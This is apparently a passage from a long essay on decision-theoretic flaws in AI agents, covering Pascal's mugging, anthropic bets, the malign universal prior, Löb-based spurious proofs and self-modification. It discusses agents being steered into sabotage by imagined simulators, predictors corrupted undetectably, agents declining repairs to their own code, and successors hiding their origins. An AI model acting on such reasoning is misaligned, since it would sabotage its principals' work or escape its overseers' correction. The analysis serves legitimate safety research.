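An agent can make the same mistake without gambling. In another of Casper's examples, an agent has a store of something valuable that doubles at every step, but it must give up a fixed amount each step to keep the store. Suppose the store holds 10 units and doubles every month, and the agent gives up 1 unit a month to keep it. Collecting now yields 10 units, and waiting a month yields 20 − 1 = 19. A month later the choice is between 20 and 39. Waiting always looks better, so an agent with no deadline never collects. After ten years it has given up 120 units and received nothing, though a firm plan to collect after one year would have left it with 40,948.

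Discounting future rewards helps only if the discount is steep. At 10% a month, the 20 units available next month are still worth 18 now. No date is best, since a later one is always better, so the agent has to settle for a date that is good enough and stick to it.

Casper also describes a version with coins. The agent starts with $2 and can quit or toss. Heads triples its money, while tails on toss number k wipes it out and costs the agent a further $k. One more toss always has a higher expected value than quitting, but an agent that always tosses again is certain to get tails eventually. It ends up $2 in debt on average, when it could have quit at the start with $2.

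Casper warns that many standard reinforcement learning methods can fall into this trap, because they value a situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The trap only works if expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. If no step can earn more than 1 unit and the discount is 1% per step, no situation is worth more than 100 units. Limits like these rule out the trap in most training set-ups. The trap is more realistic for an agent whose instructions set no limit, such as one told to make a fund as large as possible without being told when to pay out. A test with a known end would miss the fault, because the agent would collect at the last opportunity.

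### Why capability matters

*In defence of fanaticism* describes a choice that Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would one day allow infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

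A weak agent managing a charity's budget would buy the bednets because it would never think of positronium. Even if somebody mentioned it, the agent would probably find no way to affect the chance of success. An agent that could master the physics and plan a research programme might think of the hypothesis and find a way to act on it.

This can change an agent's behaviour quickly. Suppose that whenever the probability of a scenario falls tenfold, the largest payoff the agent can think of grows a hundredfold. A scenario with probability one in 10ⁿ then pays 100ⁿ and adds 10ⁿ to expected utility. Let the agent's ordinary work be worth a million units. If the agent considers scenarios down to one in 1,000, none adds more than 1,000 units of expected utility, so it keeps working. If it becomes more capable and considers scenarios down to one in a trillion, the remotest adds a trillion units,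 and it abandons its work to pursue that one. Because the same decision procedure produces both results, good behaviour at the lower level of ability is weak evidence of good behaviour at the higher one.

Evaluators can test for the simplest form of this flaw by sending the agent a mugger's message. The situation doesn't have to be real, since the agent only has to give the promise some tiny probability. But an agent that has learned to distrust strangers who promise too much may still act on an unlikely hypothesis of its own.

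### Every repair has a price

Beckstead and Thomas show why the flaw is hard to remove. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

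A rule for valuing gambles can accept every swap in the chain, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, or reject some swap however much larger the payoff becomes, which they call timidity. Otherwise it has to violate the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent with such circular preferences could be led through a series of trades back to where it started, paying a little at each step, so the usual remedies are forms of timidity.

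### Bounded utility

The simplest remedy is to cap utility. If Pascal's utility could never exceed that of a million happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most 10⁶ / 10¹⁶ days, or one ten-billionth of a day. A cap also makes the St Petersburg game worth a finite amount and ends the procrastination trap, because waiting is no longer worthwhile once the store is near the cap.

The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. For example, an agent that counts benefits one for one up to a total of 100, and ignores anything beyond that, might have to choose between 10 units for certain and a 50% chance of 30.

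| Situation | 10 for certain | Even chance of 30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else of value exists | 10 | 15 | gamble |
| Both prizes are ten times larger | 100 | 50 | certainty |
| 90 units already exist elsewhere | 100 | 95 | certainty |

Wilkinson objects to both reversals. If value is what matters, multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't change which option is better. The 90 units, which might be the happiness of people in ancient Egypt, shouldn't change it either. An agent with this cap might have to study Egyptology before deciding how to spend money today. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar complaint about distant galaxies. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and others criticize the argument from remote events. Wilkinson (2023) defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

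A cap doesn't stop an agent from pursuing long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the cap, and further benefits hardly count. Suppose they count a billionth as much as they would if the past was horrible. Helping all 10 billion people alive only if the past was good is then worth about 10 units. Helping 100,000 people only if the past was horrible, which has a probability of one in 1,000, is worth 100. The agent therefore acts as if the past was horrible.

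For safety, a limit on how bad an agent can rate an outcome is more worrying than a limit on how good it can rate one. Suppose an agent can't rate any outcome below −100, and it is in a disaster it rates at −95. It can leave things as they are or take a gamble with a 10% chance of restoring normal conditions (0) and a 90% chance of making the disaster a thousand times worse. The agent still can't rate the worse disaster below −100, so the gamble is worth at least −90 and the agent takes it.

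The cap also has to work when the agent is unsure that utility is capped. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that averages over theories of value in the way expected utility theory suggests must be reckless if it gives any credence to recklessness. If the agent is 99% sure that utility has a cap, the mugger can offer a hundred times as much to make up for the 1% chance that it doesn't.

### Ignoring small probabilities

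A second remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in 100,000, Pascal keeps his wallet. But any outcome can be divided into finer ones. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of 1/2, while each exact way of spending those years has a probability below the threshold. An agent that applied the threshold to these finer outcomes would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that ignores the best and worst tails of the distribution of outcomes, except to break ties.

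Even this version gives odd results near the threshold. It can prefer saving one life to saving 10⁸⁰ lives because the chance of saving the one is a trillionth of a percent higher. With a threshold of one in 100,000, an agent also accepts about 11,500 of the devil's swaps before it refuses one, and by then its ticket is almost worthless.

Ignoring tiny probabilities creates a more practical problem for an AI agent that acts very often. If the agent ignores a one-in-two-million risk of a fatal accident in each of a billion decisions, it will cause 500 fatal accidents on average. Designers could avoid this by applying the threshold for ignoring risks to all the agent's decisions together instead of to each one, but they would have to know how many decisions the agent and its copies will make.

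### Penalising claims of great influence

The third remedy changes the agent's beliefs instead of its utilities. Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested that a hypothesis on which one agent decides the fate of N others should have a prior probability of about 1/N, because very few agents could be in such a position. If the mugger promises to save N lives, the expected number saved is then about N × 1/N = 1, multiplied by the strength of the evidence for his story, so promising to save more lives does not make his offer more attractive.

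*Pascal's Muggle* is named for a drawback of this remedy. Even when the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, the agent refuses to believe that it can save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ people. It would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome the penalty, and human eyes deliver roughly a million bits a second. The agent would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that the agent's actions could affect that many people.

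The penalty is much easier to overcome when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky estimates that if the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the hypothesis that people on Earth will decide its fate would have a prior probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that. For an agent that controls the electricity supply of 300 million people, 28 bits would be enough. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying but knows of nothing better than combining it with the usual penalty for complexity.

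### Should the agent take the long shot?

Wilkinson thinks these costs are a reason to accept what he calls fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough payoff is better than any guaranteed modest payoff. He argues that people's intuitions against it deserve little weight. In one study, jurors were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

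The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value makes sense only over many repetitions, and a person lives only once. Wilkinson replies that a great many agents make moral choices, so across all of them even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed. A widely copied AI agent can repeat a gamble more often than a person can, but not often enough to justify Pascalian bets. If its copies accepted a billion bets at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the chance of winning even one would be one in 10 million.

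Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless agent prefers the St Petersburg game to each of its possible results and, on weak further assumptions, prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite one. Only proof that the infinite payoff is impossible could then get the agent to return to its work.

Philosophers may well be right that every option has serious problems, but a designer's choice is easier because some of those problems arise more often than others. A cap on utility set well above the stakes of an agent's actual tasks gives strange results mostly in cases about galaxies and 10⁸⁰ lives, while a reckless agent can be exploited by anyone who can send it a message. The designer also has good reason to prefer the cap to a probability threshold, since an agent that ignores small risks does harm in ordinary work. Whether developers can leave the philosophical question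 for later is a separate debate.

### Bets for an agent that forgets

An AI agent may also be uncertain about its own situation. It may not know how many copies of it are running, or whether it has faced the same decision before and had its memory erased. In such cases, its rule for forming beliefs can conflict with its rule for choosing actions.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because she could be in any of three wakings and only one of them follows heads.

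Casper describes a pair of bets that make a halfer who follows CDT lose $2 whatever happens. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs her $13 on heads and pays $16 on tails. It is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, he offers a bet that pays $11 on heads and costs $9 on tails. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats what she does on any other day as fixed, so she values this bet at $1 and accepts again.

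- heads: −13 + 11 = −$2
- tails: 16 − 9 − 9 = −$2

She overlooks that she will take the second bet twice if the coin landed tails. A thirder who follows CDT declines it, because she already considers tails twice as likely as heads. A halfer who follows EDT also declines. She takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way on both days, so she counts a loss of $18 if the coin landed tails.

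A thirder who follows EDT makes both corrections and so counts tails too heavily. She declines Casper's second bet, but the bookmaker can reverse the scheme. On Sunday he offers her a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and at each waking he offers one that loses $14 on heads and wins $4 on tails. She accepts every bet and again loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. The table gives the value each kind of agent places on accepting a waking bet.

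| | Heads +$11, tails −$9 | Heads −$14, tails +$4 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | +$1.00, accepts | −$5.00 |
| CDT, thirder | −$2.33 | −$2.00 |
| EDT, halfer | −$3.50 | −$3.00 |
| EDT, thirder | −$8.33 | +$0.67, accepts |

Neither belief is therefore safe or unsafe by itself, and the EDT halfer isn't safe in every case either. In a variant that Casper reports, Beauty always wakes twice, once on Monday and once on Tuesday. One coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black, and a second decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that pays $22 if the Tuesday room is grey and costs $20 if it is the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she is offered a bet that costs $24 if the Tuesday room is grey and pays $9 if it is the opposite colour. Halfers and thirders agree that in such a room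 the chance of "opposite" is 2/3. Under CDT, she values the second bet at −$2 and declines it. Under EDT, she counts two wins if the colours are opposite, because she would take the bet in both rooms. She therefore values it at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4 and accepts, which loses her $2 overall however the coins land.

Policy selection avoids all three losses without requiring the agent to form a belief on waking. On Sunday, the agent adds up what each complete plan would earn and finds that taking only the first bet is best.

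An AI agent without memory between sessions could easily be in Beauty's position, for example if a company starts one instance on quiet days and two on busy days. Casper suggests that training could instil either belief. A system rewarded once per experiment for guessing the coin correctly would learn to reason like a halfer, and one rewarded at every waking would learn to reason like a thirder. A developer might choose the scoring rule for convenience and unknowingly create a losing combination.

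### Agents that think they may be simulated

An agent can also be unsure whether its surroundings are real. Casper sees this uncertainty as a possible safety measure. An agent has a reason to behave if it believes that it is probably in a simulation and that the people running the simulation will shut it down for misbehaving.

This works better if the agent's utility has a cap. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance it is in a simulation. Behaving well earns it 90 units either way, and misbehaving earns nothing in a simulation. If misbehaving in the real world earns at most 100 units, the expected value of misbehaving is 1 unit, so the agent behaves. If it could earn a million units, the expected value is 10,000, so the agent misbehaves. Casper adds that the agent's belief that it is in a simulation may fade if nobody ever intervenes.

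The same belief could also let somebody other than the developers steer the agent. Suppose it thinks that a distant civilisation runs 999 simulated copies of it for every real one, and will reward each copy that sabotages a certain project. Sabotage earns a simulated copy 1 unit and costs the real agent 500. The agent can't tell which it is, so it values sabotage at

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = +0.499

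and goes ahead. The civilisation need not exist, because all that matters is what the agent believes about it.

How readily an agent comes to believe it is simulated depends on whether it reasons like a halfer or a thirder. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is running a billion copies of it. A halfer thinks the chance that it is one of those copies is about one in a million. A thirder gives more weight to worlds that contain more copies of it, so it concludes that it is almost certainly simulated (99.9%). This makes an agent that follows the thirder's rule much easier to steer, although the same rule protected a CDT agent from the bookmaker.

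One defence is to give the agent aims that concern only the real world. If it cares about its client's actual money, a reward inside a simulation is worth nothing to it, so it has only the harm from sabotage to consider. But this doesn't protect the agent if someone can influence its predictions about the real world.

### The universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the universal prior can be influenced in this way. A predictor that uses it considers every possible program, discards those that don't match the data so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the core of the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, since the laws of a universe can be very simple, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. If those beings work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior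 for important decisions, they have a reason to control what their own universe's program outputs.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a decision. People ask a predictor to forecast what a researcher in a sealed room will conclude after a year's thought. The beings could arrange for their program to match all the data up to that forecast and then output the answer that suits them. Testing the predictor on past data would not expose the program, because its earlier predictions would all be correct.

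The beings' program also has to outweigh the honest one. An honest program must describe the laws of our universe and then pick out the right stream of data within it. The beings' program has to describe only their universe and a simple place to read the output, because the beings can find an important stream themselves. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* quotes Christiano's description of how they would do this: they would sample civilisations that use such predictors and favour those whose predictions are most worth corrupting. If this made their program 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about 1,000 times the weight.

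Nobody knows whether it would be shorter, and the response argues that programs of this kind do not make up most of the prior. The beings would also have to share their influence with rivals who want different answers. A critic in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that to control the prior, the beings must understand it well enough using less computing power than the prior takes to use. The reply there is that such gaps are common, because the same problem usually has both fast and slow solutions.

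A more basic objection is that this isn't an attack. If a good reasoner would conclude that it may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then it should expect the interference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by someone who held this view and partly gave it up. The universal prior doesn't build in the assumption that an agent is using it to make predictions, whereas the beings can start from that assumption. They can therefore pick out the data that matter with a shorter description than the honest program needs. This advantage doesn't depend on whether they are telling the truth.

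No one can run the universal prior exactly, because it requires running every possible program, and a trained network is far too small to simulate a universe with a civilisation in it. The literal argument therefore applies to an idealised predictor. But *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* claims that a simpler and more general argument works without the universal prior. A capable agent can be influenced by others without simulating them. It only has to think that they may be simulating it and work out what they would want. A weaker agent would be unlikely to do this.

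## Whether an agent would find and repair its own flaw

People found the flaws described so far by thinking through short examples, so a very capable agent could presumably find them too. It might learn from its losses, or examine its decision procedure and install a better one. Each method works for some flaws but fails for others, because the agent has to use the flawed procedure to interpret its losses and judge possible repairs.

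### What experience can teach

An agent gets no data about an option it never takes. Suppose a purchasing agent tries a new supplier who delivers 95% of orders on time. There is a 1 in 400 chance that the first two orders both arrive late. If they do, the agent may wrongly decide that the supplier is unreliable and never order there again, and nothing it observes afterwards will contradict that belief. If 10,000 agents each try such a supplier, about 25 of them will have their first two orders arrive late and may make this lasting mistake.

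The usual remedy is exploration, which means making the agent sometimes act against its own judgement. If it sends one order in 100 to the rejected supplier regardless of what it believes, after 1,000 orders it will have ten more deliveries as evidence, and at least nine of them will probably have arrived on time.

Exploration is less reliable when someone predicts the agent's behavior. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals during random exploration, it may benefit, because the interviewer could not foresee the theft or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But an agent that learned from this to steal regularly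 would not be hired.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes, but takes only box B in a random 1% of rounds. The predictor forecasts what the agent normally does, so she leaves box B empty. In the agent's records, one-boxing earns nothing and two-boxing earns $1,000. These records are accurate, but they only cover rounds in which the predictor expected two-boxing. To find out what a habit of one-boxing would earn, the agent would have to take one box until the predictor came to expect it, and lose $1,000 a round in the meantime.

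### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that reasons about itself can also form a false belief about an option without any bad experience of it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent always finds such a proof, even though one would expect none to exist.

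The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. For any statement P, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
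3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof contains no error, so thinking for longer does not help the agent. The statement "If it takes the $10 it gets $0" is true of this agent only because it won't take the $10. The agent goes wrong by treating the statement as information about what the $10 is worth.

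Some simple fixes work only in easy cases. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first will take the $10 here, because it can quickly show that the $10 is worth $10. But if the world is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about as short, so the agent finds the spurious one first. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help much either. If it is 95% sure that it faces this problem, the same argument can still hold within that 95%. And if it is unsure only because its hardware might fail, it may assume, like the agent that took $1 instead of $100 for fear of cosmic rays, that it would take the better option only if it were damaged.

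Löb's original theorem applies to reasoners with unlimited time and memory. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources, so running on a real computer does not by itself protect an agent from such proofs. The theorem can also help agents cooperate. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two such programs both find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever.

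### The troll bridge

The standard way to block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it becomes certain it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, it then can't prove that it will leave the $10 behind, so the spurious proof fails. But Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the rule leads to a different bad proof.

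An agent wants to get past a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and it counts the chicken rule as a bad reason. The agent weighs probabilities and believes everything it can prove. Apart from the chicken rule, it crosses only if it expects more from crossing than from wading. It can reason like this:

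1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed lead to −10.
4. Therefore, if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, so it wades. But an agent with consistent logic never triggers the chicken rule, so the bridge would have held if the agent had walked across. Even if an explosion lost the agent only 0.000001, it would still give up the 10 for crossing safely, because it treats the explosion as certain instead of weighing the risk.

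A record of safe crossings doesn't protect the agent either. An agent that learns from repeated crossings and also looks for proofs may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then discover the argument and stop. In that case, further thought makes it abandon a correct belief that it learned from experience, which is the reverse of what people usually expect from a more capable agent.

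The implications of these problems for trained systems are less clear. A trained network does not normally choose by searching for proofs about its own code. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing the bridge if its initial expectation of success is high enough. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to explore, the learner may stop crossing, which is a reasonable response. *Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, not to forecast how intelligent machines will fail. People who work on the troll bridge likewise treat it as a test for theories and do not rank it high among the dangers of AI.

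Self-confirming beliefs could well occur in trained agents too. Suppose a language model that works as an agent reads in its notes that it never uses a certain tool. It infers that there must have been a good reason, avoids the tool again, and adds another entry to the notes. This failure does not depend on a theorem, and an engineer can correct it by making the agent try the tool. The two problems are therefore weak evidence that trained agents will pass up obvious gains, but better evidence against assuming that more reasoning always removes a mistake.

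### Before and after the copy

An agent could also reason directly about which decision procedure it should use, without relying on experience. Soares and Fallenstein consider the objection that developers can therefore leave decision theory to the system, since choosing a procedure is itself a decision problem. They agree that an intelligent system would generally have reason to improve its procedure, and that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself could remove much of its bad behaviour, but they deny that it would end up with a satisfactory procedure.

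Their main example is a CDT agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier. Events happen in this order:

- t = 1: the agent can rewrite itself
- t = 2: someone copies it
- t = 3: the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves
- t = 4: they play

At t = 1, whatever the agent writes into its code will also be in the copy. If it keeps following CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. So CDT recommends the rewrite.

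If the agent misses this chance, then at t = 3 the copy already exists and nothing the agent does will influence it. As in the earlier calculation, defecting then looks better by 1 whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone. The copy reaches the same conclusion, and each gets 1. The agent has the same aims and knowledge of the game as it had at t = 1, but CDT no longer counts the copy's behaviour as an effect of the agent's choice.

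The order of events matters for AI systems because developers usually finish training a model before they start many instances of it. An instance that first gets the chance to rewrite itself after release is therefore already at t = 3 relative to all the others. It would have a causal reason to cooperate with copies made from it later, but not with the thousand that started work on the same day.

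A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself may pay for other ways to control its later behaviour. In an example from Arbital, an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. After the predictor has gone, somebody unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100. The agent accepts, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. It has then spent $200 and ended up where it would have been without hiring the assistant.

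### Son-of-CDT

Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose to install in itself or its successors. Suppose the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. From then on, it can affect what predictors will learn about it and what future copies will be like, but it can't affect anything that people have already learned or copied. According to Arbital, it should therefore install a procedure that treats the two cases differently:

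| | Scan or copy made at 6 a.m. | Scan or copy made at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy | defects | cooperates |

The predictor who scanned the agent at 6 a.m. may be just as accurate, because she can foresee that it will rewrite itself at 7 and what it will do afterwards. But the agent can't change what she saw, so it regards her forecast as fixed.

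FDT needs no such cut-off time, and an FDT agent has no comparable reason to replace its procedure. On its own, that is only weak evidence for FDT. Arbital points out that a rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option would also recommend itself, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal" and "Logical".

The 7 a.m. rule is also only an approximation. A CDT agent installs whatever procedure it expects to have the best effects, so the result depends on whom it expects to meet. If it expected someone to give a large reward to agents that choose alphabetically, it would make itself choose alphabetically. Developers who understand the original agent well might therefore still not know what it would turn into.

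A CDT agent can make its characteristic mistake while choosing its successor. Some participants in online debates about Son-of-CDT think this choice raises no special problem, because developers who trust an agent's decisions should trust this one too, and developers who don't are in trouble anyway. That argument is reasonable if the agent's procedure goes wrong only in rare situations that don't include choosing a successor.

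### Declining the repair

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant of Counterfactual Blackmail called Retro Blackmail. The virus and the sums are the same as before ($100 million if the agent pays, $150 million if it refuses), but the researcher now has a copy of the agent's original source code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to attack, the agent may rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. She knows this and accounts for it by working out what an agent with the original code would do with that opportunity.

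The agent would clearly do well to accept the rewrite, or patch. An agent with its original code would then accept too, so the researcher would foresee a refusal and leave it alone. But a CDT agent regards the instance that she reasons about as separate from itself. Let r be its probability that this instance accepts the patch. If so, there will be no attack. If not, there will be one, whatever the real agent does. The agent's expected losses are:

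- with the patch: (1 − r) × $150 million
- without the patch: (1 − r) × $100 million

The patch looks worse for every r below 1, so the agent declines it. If the agent is sure the simulated instance will decline, r is zero and the patch seems to cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would then pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch. If it thought the simulated instance equally likely to accept or decline, it would pay up to $25 million.

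The researcher sees from the original code that the agent declines the patch, so she attacks. The agent has already spent $49 million to avoid the patch, and it now pays her another $100 million. If it had accepted the patch, it would have lost nothing.

It would not help if the agent could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained the code. She would still study the original version, and once a CDT agent is running, it can't affect what that version does. Causal policy selection has the same problem. Only the people who write the original code can fix it, because only their choices cause what she finds there.

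The result depends on the researcher ignoring everything the agent does after she gets the code. Suppose instead that she checks its current code before deciding with probability v, and that the agent is sure the original code would decline the patch. With the patch, the agent loses $150 million only if she doesn't check, an expected loss of (1 − v) × $150 million. Without it, the agent loses $100 million either way. CDT therefore recommends the patch if v is above one third. An agent could often repair its flaw if it can prove to others what code it now runs, but not if they hold old copies of it and ignore any such proof.

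### What other agents would repair

An EDT agent would accept the patch in Retro Blackmail, at least before the attack, because its own acceptance is evidence that the simulated instance accepts too. But it has other faults to repair. An EDT agent that considers the scandal letter before it arrives will see that refusing to pay costs far less on average, and will rewrite itself to refuse. Once the letter has arrived, refusing means that there is a scandal, so the agent no longer wants the repair.

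In some other cases, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent will repair itself once it has learned certain facts. Casper describes one that philosophers call counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid her $1 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks for the $1. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50. After learning that the coin landed tails, the agent can only lose $1 by paying, so under either theory it refuses and leaves its code alone.

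The table shows what each agent would do if it could rewrite itself at the time stated.

| | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with a copy, before the copying | rewrites itself | already cooperates |
| Dilemma with a copy, after the copying | declines | already cooperates |
| Retro Blackmail, before the attack | declines | rewrites itself |
| Letter about a scandal, before it arrives | already refuses to pay | rewrites itself |
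| Letter about a scandal, after it arrives | already refuses to pay | declines |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | declines | declines |

An agent whose utility has no upper limit has even less reason to repair itself. Suppose it values its ordinary work at a million units and a long shot at a trillion. Capping its utility would make it give up the long shot, so by its own calculation it would lose nearly a trillion units. The procrastinating agent, which never collects from a store that doubles every month, would gain from repairing itself by committing to a collection date. But a later date is always better, and the agent loses nothing by waiting until next month to choose one, so it postpones the repair too.

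### The ultimatum game

These results leave open how much a self-repaired agent's remaining faults would matter. Michael Cohen and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on Facebook in 2018. Cohen was more than 99% sure that building a superintelligent causal decision theorist with good aims would turn out well. He accepted that it would soon stop following causal decision theory, but he trusted whatever it would become.

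Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A CDT responder will accept a single cent, since that is better than nothing and its answer can't change the offer. A rival that follows a logical decision theory (the family to which FDT belongs) can exploit this by proposing to keep $9.99. As responder, it can exploit a CDT proposer by predictably refusing anything less than $9.99. The CDT agent then does best by offering $9.99 and keeping a cent. Over a million such deals, it would earn $10,000, compared with $5 million from equal splits.

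Cohen asked why the agent couldn't foresee this and replace itself with something unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky answered that the agent would see no reason to. When it designs its successor, it predicts that a future rival will already have worked out what the original agent would do and will keep refusing less than $9.99. It treats that refusal as a fact it can't influence. A successor that insists on $5 would then get nothing and one that gives in would get a cent, so the agent builds one that gives in. The rival refuses because it can foresee this.

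The argument holds only if the agent is almost certain that the rival will refuse to compromise. Let g be the agent's probability that the rival will hold out for $9.99 whatever successor it meets, and suppose that otherwise the rival will accept an equal split from a stubborn successor. A stubborn successor then expects 5 × (1 − g) dollars, and a compliant one gets at least a cent, so the agent should build the stubborn one unless g is above 99.8%. It can hardly be that sure about a rival that does not exist yet. A less greedy rival would be more dangerous, because if it demanded $7, a compliant successor would keep $3, and the agent would build one if g was above 40%.

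Cohen also questioned what counts as a successor. If the rival mistreats every agent created after a causal decision theorist has existed, it will mistreat every new agent, because some people have already been causal decision theorists. If it treats some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent will build that kind. Yudkowsky responded that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen wasn't persuaded, because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects. Cohen seems right about this, for the same reason that the 7 a.m. rule is only an approximation.

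Another participant, Linda Linsefors, observed that the rival has to know where the successor came from. A successor might hide its history, pretend it had always followed a logical decision theory, or leave the rival unsure. This would work better for an agent built in secret than for a commercial product whose makers have published how they trained it.

Cohen's last reply was that a first superintelligence would become dominant and prevent any challenger from appearing, so it would never have to play against one. He admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal of Yudkowsky's argument. The reply also doesn't apply if several agents of similar ability appear at about the same time.

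The two were closer on what to build first. Yudkowsky thought a CDT agent could plausibly be adequate for a limited task if it considered only things near in space, time and probability, lacked superhuman ability in some areas, and could not rewrite itself freely. He thought developers should still study the better theories to learn which restrictions such an agent needs.

A good repair need not consist of refusing every bad offer. Arbital proposes that an agent that thinks $5 is fair should accept a lower offer q with probability

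(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The responder would accept $4 of the $10 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would average just under $5. One who tried to keep $9.99 would succeed about half the time and average about $4.97. The proposer never gains by offering less than the fair amount, and two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness still reach a deal most of the time. A CDT agent would have reason to install this acceptance rule in a successor if it expected rivals to study the successor before making offers.

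### Do capable agents converge?

In a more recent forum discussion, someone asked why MIRI's founders thought that people needed to solve decision theory before building a self-improving AI. The founders expected such an AI to start with many bad components and replace them, and the questioner wanted to know why its decision theory would be an exception.

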